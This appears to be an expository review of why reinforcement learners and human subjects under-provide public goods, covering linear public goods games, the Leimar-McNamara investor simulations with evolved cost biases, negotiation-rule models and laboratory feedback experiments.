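# Under-Provision of Public Goods among Reinforcement Learners

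## Public goods games, learning from reward, and partners' responses

A public good benefits every member of a group, including those who don't pay for it. Street lighting is the usual example, because a household benefits from the lamps even if it pays nothing for them. Each member therefore has a reason to let others pay, and economic theory predicts that groups relying on voluntary payment will get too little of the good. Economists call this shortfall under-provision, meaning that total contributions are below the level that would give the group its highest total payoff.

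Reinforcement learners are agents, living or artificial, that adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive. In a lasting group, when one member gives more, the others may give more in return or take the opportunity to give less. An agent that learns only from its immediate payoff may never connect those reactions with its own earlier choice. Missing the connection makes it contribute too little when the others would give more in return, but more than it otherwise would when they would give less.

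### The linear public goods game

Most of the research uses a public goods game, in which each player pays privately for a contribution whose benefit all players share. In the linear version, N players each receive an endowment e at the start of a round. Each player puts some amount c into a common pool and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r and divides the result equally among all N players, including any who gave nothing. If C stands for the sum of all contributions, a player's payoff for the round is

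payoff = e − c + (r/N) × C

A player who contributes one more unit loses that unit but raises C by one, which returns r/N to the player. The player's payoff therefore changes by r/N − 1, which is a loss whenever r is smaller than N. The size of this loss does not depend on what the others give, so keeping everything gives the highest payoff regardless of their contributions. When every player keeps everything, nobody can gain by deviating alone, so this is the Nash equilibrium of the game played once (the one-shot equilibrium).

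The sum of all N payoffs, however, is Ne − C + rC, or Ne + (r − 1)C, which rises with C whenever r is greater than 1, so the group does best when everyone contributes everything. When r is between 1 and N, each player still does best by contributing nothing, and *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* gives this range as the condition for a social dilemma.

Laboratories often use four players, a multiplier of 1.6 and an endowment of 20, and *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* works out the payoffs for that version. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. Each unit contributed returns 0.4 to the contributor, who loses 0.6 on net, while the group's total rises by 0.6.

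The contributor's loss depends on r/N and the group's gain depends on r, so the gain can change while the loss stays the same. In *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, subjects played in groups of 10 or 100, with the return per unit (r/N) held at 0.3. A contributor lost 0.7 per unit contributed in both cases, but the group's net gain per unit was 2 in the small groups and 29 in the large ones.

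Human subjects rarely start at the equilibrium. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) note in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that average contributions typically begin well above zero and then decline over the rounds.

### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learner does not need a description of the game. It tries an action, observes the reward, and becomes more or less likely to repeat it. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways of doing this.

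The first relies on value estimates. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this type, the learner keeps a table with one number for each combination of a state (what it currently perceives) and an action. The number estimates how much reward will follow, now and later. After each round the learner revises the entry for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state)

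The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much next round's reward counts relative to this round's. The weight shrinks with each further round, so at a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts about 35 per cent as much as one received now. At a discount factor of zero, the method describes an immediate-reward learner, which adjusts its behaviour only by the current round's payoff.

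Suppose such a learner can contribute either 0 or 20 in the four-player game. Its reward estimates for these two options approach 44 and 32 if its partners contribute everything, and 20 and 8 if they contribute nothing. Contributing 0 earns 12 more in both cases, so the learner settles on keeping its money, apart from occasional exploratory tries. Four learners of this kind end up with 20 each, although each would have earned 32 if all had contributed 20.

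Policy-gradient methods replace the table with a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action. The learner adjusts the numbers in that rule to make actions that brought more reward more likely. Each unit it contributes above its usual amount lowers its reward by 0.6 on average, so its usual contribution drifts towards zero. Actor-critic methods combine a policy with a value estimate. In *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias*, Leimar and McNamara (2019) simulated investors of this type, with no discounting and no state, and found that they approached the one-shot equilibrium even though the same groups stayed together across rounds.

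Single-agent learning theory assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. An independent learner makes the same assumption in a group, treating the other learners as part of the environment. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is valid as long as the others' policies stay the same. When the others are also learning, the environment changes, partly because the learner's own actions affect the experience the others learn from.

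### Direct and indirect effects

A change in one player's strategy affects that player's payoff by two routes. Write V for player i's long-run payoff, xᵢ for the player's own strategy (its usual contribution, say) and xⱼ for the strategy or behaviour of partner j. The full effect of a small change in xᵢ is then

dV/dxᵢ = ∂V/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ (∂V/∂xⱼ) × (dxⱼ/dxᵢ)

The first term is the direct effect, with all partners held fixed. The sum is the indirect effect. For each partner, it multiplies how much the partner's behaviour changes in response by how much that change is worth to player i. *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues, 2023) uses the same decomposition, written for costs, to define an equilibrium in which each player holds a conjecture about how the other will respond. The equilibrium is consistent when the conjectures match what the players actually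 do.

For the four-player game with r = 1.6, ignoring timing, the formula becomes −0.6 + 0.4 × (total response of the three partners). An immediate-reward learner takes into account only the −0.6, not the partners' responses.

Ignoring the second term, the indirect effect, is a mistake only if partners respond to what a player contributes. If they give nothing whatever happens, the indirect effect is zero, and a perfectly far-sighted player would also give nothing. Repeated games usually have many equilibria, and partners respond to each other in some but not in others. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example of the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same conflict between private and joint interest. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium, and so is mutual tit-for-tat,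 in which each player copies the other's last move and both earn more. A group may therefore be stuck at zero contributions because its learners overlook their partners' responses or because their partners don't respond, and the final level of contributions doesn't show which.

### Responses in play and responses through learning

Partners can respond in two ways, and learners find one much easier to pick up than the other.

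A partner with a fixed strategy can still react to events. Take the rule "give what the others gave on average last round". The rule never changes, but the contributions that follow from it do. This is a response in play. It arrives one round later and does so reliably, which means that a Q-learner can discover it by trial and error if it has both a positive discount factor and some memory of the previous round. Neither is enough alone. With memory but no discounting of the future into the present, the learner sees its partners' reaction and never credits the action that produced it. With a positive discount factor but no memory, every action leads to the same next state, so the future term in the update is identical for all actions and drops out of the comparison. (Policy-gradient methods that credit each action with the discounted rewards of later rounds can manage without the memory.)

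A partner's response through learning is less direct. A contribution changes the partner's payoff, which changes the partner's estimates or policy, and then the partner's behavior. Raising an agent's discount factor generally fails to capture this effect, because learners usually add up rewards within an episode, a bounded stretch of play, while partners typically revise their policies between episodes. The effect is also small. Meulemans and colleagues show that when a partner learns from a batch of B games played in parallel, a single action shifts the partner's update by an amount of order 1/B. Kim and colleagues derive a policy-gradient theorem with separate terms for the effect of the agent's current policy, its influence on its own later learning, and its influence on peers' later learning. Ordinary policy-gradient methods omit the peer term, but opponent shaping, which trains an agent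 to take account of how its actions change what others learn, includes it.

Whether a learner can take its partners' learning into account depends on how long an episode lasts. In *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024) placed one deep reinforcement learner (a learner whose policy is a neural network) among three simulated conditional cooperators, players who contribute more when others contribute more. The conditional cooperators learned from their own payoffs but were reset at the start of each 25-round game, and the network trained on the sum of its rewards over whole games. The partners' learning therefore happened within a single episode, where the network could treat it like any other regularity. Total contributions were 8.22 per cent higher than in groups of four conditional cooperators. However, the network was rewarded for its partners' contributions,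 not its own payoff, so the result leaves open whether influencing them would have been worthwhile for a self-interested agent.

Learning partners do not always respond, either. In the linear game, a partner that compares actions by their immediate payoff learns that contributing a unit earns it 0.6 less than keeping it, however much the others contribute. There is therefore no systematic indirect effect through its learning for other players to overlook. The simulated cooperators in Kulkarni and Brunswicker's model do respond, because they judge a payoff against a fixed aspiration level. Generosity from others lifts their payoff above that level and reinforces whatever they were doing at the time, which may be giving or keeping.

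### Why the sign of the response matters

A response is reciprocal when partners contribute more after a player contributes more, and less after it contributes less. The indirect effect then increases the player's reward from giving, and a learner that ignores it accounts only for the direct loss.

Contributing is worthwhile only if partners respond strongly enough to offset the immediate loss. In the game with N = 4 and r = 1.6, a player who contributes one unit loses 0.6 net in the current round. If each of the three partners responds by contributing an extra fraction m of a unit once, in the next round, the first player receives 0.4 × 3m = 1.2m, which is worth 1.2mγ now, where γ is the discount factor. This exceeds 0.6 only if mγ > 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, each partner must return more than 0.56 of the unit. With a discount factor of 0.5 or less, contributing isn't worthwhile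 even if each partner returns the whole unit.

The threshold is hard to meet even when the other players match contributions perfectly. *The determinants of trust*, a six-country study that used the same four-player game, measures conditional cooperation by the slope of a subject's contribution on the average contribution of the other three. Perfect matching gives a slope of 1. But one player's extra unit raises that average by only a third of a unit, so m is 1/3 and a single round of replies never covers the cost of that unit.

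Three perfect matchers also respond to one another, however, so a single extra unit leads each of them to give an extra 1/3 in the next round, 2/9 in the one after, then 4/27, and so on. The series adds up to one full unit per partner, worth 1.2 to the original giver before discounting. With discounting, the gain exceeds the 0.6 cost if the slope of the partners' matching rule times the discount factor is above 0.75, provided the partners keep to their rule and nobody hits the limit of the endowment. In that case, a learner that ignores the reciprocal response contributes less than would serve its own interest. Below 0.75, ignoring the response makes no difference, because a learner that understood it perfectly would also keep its money.

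In a compensating response, by contrast, partners contribute less after a player contributes more, and vice versa. The linear game's incentives do not produce this response, because the loss on each contributed unit is constant. It arises when the good has diminishing returns, so that each contribution makes the next one less valuable.

An invented two-player game illustrates the effect. Each player receives a benefit of 6T − T²/2 from total contributions T and bears a cost of a²/2 for contributing a. If one player gives a, the other's best reply is (6 − a)/2, so the partner withdraws half a unit for every unit added. Two players who ignore this response settle at the one-shot equilibrium of 2 each, for a total of 4. The best total for the group is 4.8. If one player anticipates the partner's reply, it cuts its contribution to 1.2, the partner raises its own to 2.4, and the total falls to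 3.6. The anticipating player's payoff rises from 14 to 14.4, while its partner's drops from 14 to 12.24. If both players reason this way, each gives 1.5 and the total falls to 3. The group under-provides in all three cases, but least when neither player anticipates the other's reply.

Economists reached a similar result for players with full foresight long before anyone applied it to learning. *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* (1991) analyses contributions that accumulate over time and finds that free riding gets worse when players can condition their contributions on the observed total. Giving now reduces what others give later, so each player gains by holding back and free riding on both present and future contributions.

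Evidence from models of animal parents is more mixed. Zheng, Weissing and Baldan (2025), in *The evolution of negotiation strategies diversifies parental cooperation*, simulated pairs whose inherited rules set each parent's feeding rate according to the other's previous rate. Earlier mathematical work had concluded that parents who negotiate in this way put in less effort than parents with fixed rates. In the new simulations, fixed rates evolved to a total of 1.06 feeds per minute. Both parents evolved reciprocal rules in 52 per cent of runs, and a representative pair reached 1.22. In another 12 per cent, both rules were compensating and one parent did all the feeding, at 1.0. These results fit the simple expectation that reciprocity raises provision and compensation lowers it, but pairs with one rule of each kind reached about 1.35 in the example given, because the compensating parent fed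 at the maximum rate while the other did far less. Although these rules evolved over generations and were not learned, the results suggest that the amount of a public good cannot be inferred directly from whether one partner reciprocates or compensates.

To find out whether a group of learners under-provides because its members overlook one another's reactions, we need to know how partners respond when one member changes its contribution, whether that member takes the response into account, and how much of the good the group provides compared with what would be best for the group.

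## Simulated investors who learn from each round's payoff

Leimar and McNamara simulated investors who share the returns on a joint project, stay in the same group for life and learn only from what they earn each round. They found that these investors never discover how their partners react to them, though they seem well placed to do so. When one investor contributes less, the partners make up part of the difference, so an investor who understood this would hold back. The learners don't understand it and therefore invest more than such an investor would, but still less than would be best for the group.

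### The investment game

In every round each of the g investors chooses an investment a. All of them receive the same benefit B, which depends on the group's average investment ā. Each also pays a cost K, which depends on its own investment and its quality q, a lasting difference in its capacity to invest:

B(ā) = B₀ + B₁ā + ½B₂ā²

K(a, q) = K₁a + ½K₁₁a² + K₁₂aq

payoff = B(ā) − K(a, q)

B₁ is positive and B₂ is negative, so each further unit of investment adds less benefit than the one before. K₁ and K₁₁ are positive, so each further unit costs more than the one before. K₁₂ is negative, so each further unit costs less for investors of higher quality. Investors start without knowing anyone's quality, including their own.

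The paper's examples use pairs (g = 2) with B₀ = 1, B₁ = 4, B₂ = −2, K₁ = 1, K₁₁ = 1 and K₁₂ = −1. If both investors have q = 1, the first and last terms of the cost cancel, leaving a²/2. Each then earns 1 + 4ā − ā² − a²/2.

Under these equations, an extra unit costs an investor a and raises the average by half a unit, which is worth 2 − ā to that investor. The benefit equals the cost when both invest 1.00, which is the one-shot equilibrium, and each earns 3.5. The extra unit is also worth 2 − ā to the partner. The group therefore does best when the combined benefit equals the cost, 4 − 2a = a, which happens when each invests 4/3 and earns 3.67.

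### How an investor learns

Each investor carries two numbers from one round to the next. One is w, its estimate of what a round will pay (the critic). The other is θ, its usual investment (the actor). In each round it draws an investment at random from a normal distribution centred on θ, with a standard deviation σ of 0.05, so that it sometimes tries a little more than usual and sometimes a little less. It then compares the payoff R with its estimate:

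δ = R − w

The difference δ is the prediction error, and both numbers change in proportion to it:

new w = w + α_w × δ

new θ = θ + α_θ × δ × (a − θ)/σ²

In the paper's example, the learning rates α_w and α_θ are 0.04 and 0.002. The last factor in the second update is positive when the investor invests more than usual and negative when it invests less. θ therefore rises when an unusually large investment earns more than expected or an unusually small one earns less than expected.

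Suppose two investors with q = 1 both usually invest 0.2 and correctly expect to earn 1.74. If one tries 0.25 while its partner stays at 0.2, it earns about 1.818, the error is 0.078, and its usual investment rises to 0.2031. If it tries 0.15 instead, it earns about 1.658, the error is −0.082, and its usual investment also rises, to 0.2033.

Each round is a separate episode, so the updates have no discount factor and don't account for later payoffs. There is only one state, so an investor acts the same way whatever happened in the previous round. Averaged over the random draws, the change in θ is α_θ times the covariance between the prediction error and (a − θ)/σ². For these payoff functions, that average equals α_θ times the slope of the investor's payoff with respect to its own investment. The partner's investment in the same round is drawn independently, so it adds noise to the update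 but doesn't bias it. Learning settles where the slope is zero for every investor, which is also the condition for the one-shot equilibrium.

Leimar and McNamara checked this by simulating populations of 24,000 investors, sorted into groups of two or three with qualities of 0 or 1. Average investments approached the one-shot predictions, with some scatter between groups because exploration is random. For a pair with one investor of each kind, the equations give investments of 0.25 for the weaker investor and 1.25 for the stronger. The weaker investor's usual investment rises above its final level, then falls as its partner learns to invest more. The weaker investor ends up earning more than the stronger one, 3.16 against 2.66.

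So partners do react, and the groups last long enough for the reaction to matter, but the reaction in any one round is very small. With the example's learning rates, one extra unit invested in a single round lowers the partner's usual investment by an average of 0.001 units. The reduction then fades by 0.3 per cent a round, so the partner withdraws a third of a unit over all later rounds. Even if an investor did weigh future rounds, that withdrawal would count for less than 0.01 of a unit with a discount factor of 0.9, and 0.25 with a discount factor of 0.999. The investor would also have to detect the reaction. A typical exploratory step of 0.05 moves the partner's usual investment by 0.00005, while the partner's actual investments vary by chance by about 0.05 from round to round.

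Leimar and McNamara doubt that animals would do much better. As Pavlov discovered, animals usually associate two events only if one closely follows the other. Leimar and McNamara treat taste aversion, the best-known exception, as a special adaptation. They argue that to learn how partners respond, an individual would need to live in several groups, vary its tendency to invest in each, and connect what it did early with what it earned much later.

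### What foresight would change

If one of the two investors settles on an amount a, its partner learns to invest (4 − a)/3. When the first investor cuts its investment by one unit, the partner learns to add a third of a unit, so the total falls by only two thirds of a unit. An investor who knew this would take it into account when choosing how much to invest.

In *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021) compare this position with that of the first player in a Stackelberg game, where one player moves first and the other replies. The first player can do better than at the equilibrium of the simultaneous game because it anticipates the reply. Its choice would look like a mistake if the second player's action were fixed.

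The following figures for the investment game are calculated from Leimar and McNamara's equations for two investors with q = 1. The first mover's best choice is to invest 8/11, or about 0.73. The partner responds by investing 12/11, or about 1.09, and total investment falls from 2 to about 1.82.

| Case | First investor | Second investor | Total | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3.67 and 3.67 |
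| Neither foresees the reply | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.50 and 3.50 |
| The first investor foresees the reply | 0.73 | 1.09 | 1.82 | 3.55 and 3.21 |
| Both expect the other to offset one third | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.24 and 3.24 |

The learners under-provide, contributing three quarters of the best total, because the one-shot incentive leaves out the benefit to the partner. Their failure to anticipate each other doesn't cause the shortfall, since anticipation would reduce provision to 68 per cent of the best total if one investor had it and 60 per cent if both did.

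When B₂ is zero, benefits don't diminish and partners don't respond to each other, as in the linear game. Each investor then settles at 2, half of the 4 that would be best for the group, even though there is no partner response to overlook.

### An evolved bias against investing

The learners can't exploit their partners' reactions, but natural selection can favor biases that do. Leimar and McNamara let the investors' perception of cost evolve over many generations. An investor of true quality q learns as if its quality were p, and the difference d = p − q is an inherited bias. A negative bias makes the cost of investing seem higher than it is. Reproduction still depends on the true payoff.

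To find out which way selection pushes, the authors ask how a small change in perceived quality alters an investor's true payoff W once everyone has finished learning. Writing K′ for the cost of one more unit and B′ for the slope of the benefit, the answer is

dW/dpᵢ = [K′(aᵢ, pᵢ) − K′(aᵢ, qᵢ)] × daᵢ/dpᵢ + (1/g) × B′(ā) × Σⱼ daⱼ/dpᵢ

The first term is the effect of the investor's own change in investment, and the second is the effect of its partners' changes. For an investor without bias, p equals q and the bracket is zero, because the investor has already learned to invest an amount at which a small change makes no difference to its payoff. The second term is negative, since partners invest less when an investor perceives itself as more able and invests more. Lowering perceived quality therefore increases the true payoff, so in any group of two or more, an investor that slightly exaggerates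 its cost earns more than one that perceives it accurately.

For two investors with q = 1, learning with perceived qualities p₁ and p₂ leads the first to invest ½ + ¾p₁ − ¼p₂. Lowering p₁ by 0.1 cuts its own investment by 0.075 and raises its partner's by 0.025, which is the same one-third offset as before. If both carry the same bias, selection stops when

−¾d − ¼(1 − d/2) = 0

This gives d = −0.4, so both investors perceive each unit as costing 0.4 more than it does. They settle at 0.8, and each earns 3.24 rather than 3.5. The bias makes everyone worse off when it is common, even though it benefits an investor who has it when it is rare.

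The result is the same as if each investor had expected the other to offset one third of any cut. A lone mutant with an unbiased partner does best with a bias of −4/11, which leads it to invest 8/11, exactly what the far-sighted first mover would choose. It does this without foresight, by reacting to each round's payoff with a distorted sense of cost. However, a mutant with a bias more negative than about −0.73 earns less than an unbiased investor would.

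The evolutionary simulations sorted newborns into groups at random, let them learn over many rounds, and made those with higher average payoffs more likely to become parents. In a population of pairs, with qualities drawn from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the average bias evolved to −0.49, against a prediction of −0.50. The predicted bias is stronger than −0.4 because these investors are less able on average. For pairs with these payoff functions, the equation gives a bias of −0.6 plus 0.2 times the pair's average quality. Newborns can't know what kind of partner they will have, and each inherits a single bias, so selection can make it right only on average.

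The bias was strongest in pairs and approached zero as groups grew. According to the equations, when everyone in a group has q = 1, the group's best investment level is 1.33 per investor at every group size, because the benefit depends on the average investment.

| Group size | Share of a cut that partners offset | Evolved bias | Investment without bias | Investment with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
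| 2 | 33% | −0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 31% | −0.28 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 24% | −0.15 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 15% | −0.05 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The bias weakens in larger groups because partners offset less of any cut, and what they do add raises the average by less, so it is worth less to the investor who made the cut. Under-provision still worsens as groups grow, even though the partners' reaction, which the learners overlook, matters less. Ten unbiased learners each invest only a quarter of the best amount.

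### Exploiting partners who learn

McNamara and colleagues found a similar bias in games where players choose between two actions instead of choosing how much to invest. In the producer-scrounger game, which is the closest to a public goods game, producers search for food and scroungers eat what the producers find. In the hawk-dove game, two animals contest a resource. A hawk takes the resource from a dove, but two hawks fight and the loser is harmed. In both games, one action benefits the rest of the group, and the other becomes more attractive when fewer individuals choose it.

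The learners keep a running average of the reward from each action, usually choose the better one, and occasionally try the other. In groups of ten playing hawk-dove, with a resource worth 2 and a fighting cost of 4, about half learned to play hawk most of the time and the other half learned to play dove. The hawks did better, but nobody could gain by switching. With random pairing within the group, each hawk earns about 0.67 per contest and each dove about 0.44. A dove that switched would face five hawks among its nine opponents and earn about 0.33.

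An individual therefore benefits from being one of the hawks while others learn to be doves. In the simulation, one individual had an inflated sense of the resource's value and the rest were unbiased. The biased individual played hawk more often, including many times when dove would have given it a higher immediate payoff. This made hawk less rewarding for its companions, who learned to play it less, and the biased individual eventually gained more than it had lost.

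When the inflation factor could evolve, it rose above 1 (no inflation) in small groups and stayed close to 1 in groups of 50. Average payoffs fell, as in the investment game. By the end, most individuals would have earned slightly more per contest as doves. But playing dove more often would not have helped any of them, because the others would have learned to play hawk more.

The producer-scrounger game has an exception in groups of three or four, where under any division into producers and scroungers, someone would gain by switching roles. In these groups the factor evolved to below 0.75, so individuals undervalued scrounging. The direction of the bias depends on the structure of the game, not on any general advantage of selfishness.

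McNamara and colleagues conclude that a rule can work well for an animal foraging alone but leave that animal open to exploitation in a group. They also dispute the view that avoiding exploitation requires a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe. Their biased learners avoid exploitation without telling one companion from another.

### Negotiation rules as a precursor

The idea behind both models comes from *Incorporating rules for responding into evolutionary games* (McNamara, Gasson and Houston, 1999). Biologists had usually assumed that each player in a two-player conflict chooses a single action, and that evolution leads each to the best action given the other's. The paper argued that opponents more often reach an outcome through a series of responses to each other, so selection acts on the rule for responding. If each player has the best rule given the other's rule,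 the action it ends up taking is generally not the best given the other's action. Leimar and McNamara kept this framework but let learning produce the responses.

The difference matters because a learned response gets its slope from the payoffs, while an inherited rule could have almost any slope. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Stability in negotiation games and the emergence of cooperation*, used this freedom to challenge the original result. In their version, each player offers

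contribution = ρ − λ × partner's contribution

The two players exchange offers until their contributions stop changing. A player with a positive λ compensates, and one with a negative λ reciprocates. McNamara, Gasson and Houston had concluded that there was a single stable outcome, in which parents provide less care than they would without negotiating. Taylor and Day showed that when both slope and intercept can evolve and the players are equally able, there is a curve of stable rules, some with lower contributions than the one-shot equilibrium and some with higher.

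Under Taylor and Day's condition, each of the two high-quality investors contributes 2(1 − λ)/(2 − λ). At λ = 1/3, the slope that learning produces, each gives 0.8, the same as with the evolved bias. At λ = 0, neither responds to the other and each gives 1. If each matches half of any increase by the other (λ = −½), each gives 1.2, and contributions approach the group's best of 4/3 as matching becomes complete. Diminishing returns put Leimar and McNamara's investors at the compensating end of this range.

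The rules on Taylor and Day's curve are only weakly stable because some mutants with a different slope do just as well as the residents. Chance can therefore move the population along the curve. In their simulations, it tended to move towards more cooperative rules, whose carriers gained from meeting one another and lost little when they met anyone else. It is unclear how widely this applies. According to *The evolution of cooperation by negotiation in a noisy world* (Ito, McNamara and colleagues, 2017), infinitely many rules can be stable at once unless individuals vary in quality, and Taylor and Day left out such variation. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, parents evolved reciprocal rules in about half of all runs, and the team offers another possible reason why such results disagree with the early mathematics. Most of the mathematical models assume that individuals negotiate beforehand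 and lose nothing by it, whereas the simulated parents have to feed their young while they negotiate.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Leimar and McNamara's convergence result applies to small learning rates. The two partners' rates can differ, and a slow learner with a fast partner still reaches the same equilibrium, because the equilibrium condition depends only on the slopes of the payoffs. With larger rates, each lucky or unlucky round shifts an investor's usual investment further, so it scatters more widely around the equilibrium. Larger rates still don't give an investor any way to credit its own action with what its partner does later.

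The lack of memory is a less serious limitation than it looks. An investor that remembered the last round would gain little, because its partner's next investment depends on a usual amount built up over hundreds of rounds, which the last round barely changes. Memory becomes useful when partners also remember the last round and react directly to it, as some Q-learners do.

Time matters more, because a biased investor profits only after its partners have learned to make up for its bias, and the advantage would shrink if groups broke up early. McNamara and colleagues gave their learners plenty of time and suggest that with less of it, selection might instead change what individuals tend to do before they have learned anything. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reviews models in which evolution shapes what players want and players then act on it. In these models, preferences that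 differ from a player's true payoff can spread when partners observe and adjust to them, but when partners can't observe them, players who simply maximise their own payoff persist. The simulated investors never observe each other's bias, but they stay together long enough for their behaviour to adjust to it.

McNamara and colleagues also assume that individuals can't recognise each other, which rules out any effect of reputation. Group members can't avoid an exploiter or treat it differently from anyone else, so they can only adjust to the average result of everyone's behaviour, as the exploiter needs them to. Recognition might make exploitation less profitable, but neither learning model includes it.

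Whether overlooking partners is good or bad for the group depends on the assumption of diminishing returns. Alger compares games in which one player's contribution makes the other's less valuable with games in which it makes the other's more valuable. In the first kind, selection favours players who contribute less than at the one-shot equilibrium, provided that both would gain if both gave a little more. In the second kind, it favours players who contribute more. If neither contribution affects the value of the other, no bias evolves.

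One of her examples is a game in which a player who contributes x while its partner contributes y earns (m + ky)x − x². A positive k means that contributions reinforce each other. By her equations, with m = 1 and k = ½, each player contributes 0.67 in the one-shot equilibrium, but the group does best when each contributes 1. A first mover who foresaw its partner's reply would contribute 0.71, and the partner would raise its contribution to 0.68. Immediate-reward learners who settled at 0.67 would therefore be contributing too little even for their own good, and foresight would bring the group closer to its best level.

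Biologists first developed negotiation models for animal parents. *Turn taking is not restricted by task specialisation* describes partial compensation as the predominant response when a partner reduces its care, but results vary considerably between species and studies, from no compensation to parents who match each other's changes.

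## People learning in laboratory public goods games

Leimar and McNamara designed their investors to learn only from payoffs. Experimental economists have long disagreed about whether people learn in the same way. They are trying to explain why contributions in the linear game start at about half of the endowment on average and then decline. Some researchers think players misjudge the game at first and then learn from their earnings that giving costs them money. Others think many players are conditional cooperators, who give less when they find free riders in the group. If players learn only from their own earnings, they hardly respond to one another, so a player who ignores the others' responses loses little. If they are conditional cooperators, a player who ignores their responses could lose a lot.

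### What each explanation predicts

Accounts based on conditional cooperation usually assume that people dislike unequal outcomes. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model, players subtract a penalty from their earnings when they earn more than others, and a penalty at least as large when they earn less. In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, if three partners give equal amounts, a player who gives one unit less gains 0.6 but ends up one unit ahead of each of them. A player whose penalty for being one unit ahead exceeds 0.6 therefore prefers to match. If one partner free rides, a player who cuts one unit still gains 0.6, but pulls ahead of only two partners and narrows the gap with the free rider. Under the model's assumptions, cutting is then always the better choice.

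The speed of the decline should then depend on who is in the group. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, infer that features of the game such as group size should not affect it. Payoff learners, by contrast, should learn more slowly when it is hard to see how their own contribution affects their earnings, and should learn to give more in games where giving raises their earnings.

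The average decline in contributions can't show whether people are imperfectly matching what others give or learning from their own payoffs. If everyone gave 95 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions that began at 49 per cent of the endowment would fall by about 2.4 percentage points in the next round and by slightly less in each round after that. Burton-Chellew and West found the same starting level and average loss per round in 237 published games, but gradual payoff learning could produce a very similar curve.

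### What players can see

Experimenters can distinguish payoff learners from conditional cooperators by controlling what players see after each round, because payoff learners need to know what they earned, while conditional cooperators need to know what others gave.

Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, ran an experiment with 236 subjects. Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) describe the set-up in *Learning in a black box*. Each subject played four games of 20 rounds, in groups of four that the experimenters reshuffled every round. Contributions were multiplied by either 1.6, in which case subjects earned most by keeping everything, or 6.4, in which case they earned most by giving everything. In the "black box" games, subjects put coins into a box that returned coins according to an undisclosed formula,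 and the instructions did not mention other players. In the standard games, subjects knew the rules and saw their group's contributions. In the enhanced games, they also saw what their groupmates had earned.

The 2015 paper compares three rules for how players change their contributions from one round to the next. Players could adjust their contributions in whichever direction raised their own income, adjust them in whichever direction raised a weighted sum of their own and their groupmates' income, or follow the others' contributions up and down. The own-income rule explained behaviour best. Subjects showed some conditional cooperation when they saw only contributions, but it disappeared when they also saw their groupmates' earnings, which anyone who understood the game could have worked out already. Any concern they had for others was more antisocial than prosocial.

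Nax and colleagues found that a fall in earnings made subjects in the black box about 12 per cent more likely to change their contribution. These subjects also tended to keep raising or lowering their contribution if doing so had increased their earnings, and to reverse direction if it had not. Subjects who knew the rules had the same habits. However, because the groups changed every round, subjects had little reason to build cooperation with particular partners.

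In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) had 616 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, play nine rounds in fixed groups of four. They used standard instructions and a multiplier of 1.6, and varied only the feedback.

| Feedback after each round | Groups | Average fall per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant downward trend |
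|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | about 1.0 | 24% |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent of the endowment when players saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 per cent when they saw only what others gave. The decline was 1.5 points a round faster when players saw their own earnings as well as others' contributions than when they saw only others' contributions, even though they could have calculated their earnings themselves. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, also found less long-run cooperation when subjects had information about their own payoffs, though in a different, competitive game.

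The effect of seeing others' contributions is less certain than Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest. They call it negligible because contributions did not decline significantly faster than with no feedback. But the estimated decline was 0.9 points a round faster, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.2 points faster to 0.5 points slower, so the effect could be as large as the 1.5 points that seeing earnings added.

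Their other tests are harder to explain by conditional cooperation. Before and after the main game, each participant played one round with computers that chose at random. Giving could not benefit anyone, but 82 per cent gave something in the first of these rounds, and the average was 41 per cent of the endowment. In the second, the average fell to between 27 and 35 per cent, depending on the feedback participants had received, and it fell most among those who had seen their earnings. Someone who had only become disillusioned with other people would have had no reason to give less to a computer.

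When the researchers asked whether a player who wants to earn the most in a single round should take others' contributions into account, only 25 per cent of participants correctly answered no. Asked about their motives, 54 per cent said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 28 per cent to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12 per cent to maximise the group's earnings.

### How quickly contributions fall

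To predict how fast payoff learners should give up contributing, Burton-Chellew and West calculate how much of the range of a player's possible payoffs depends on the player's own choice. They call this share influence:

influence = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)]

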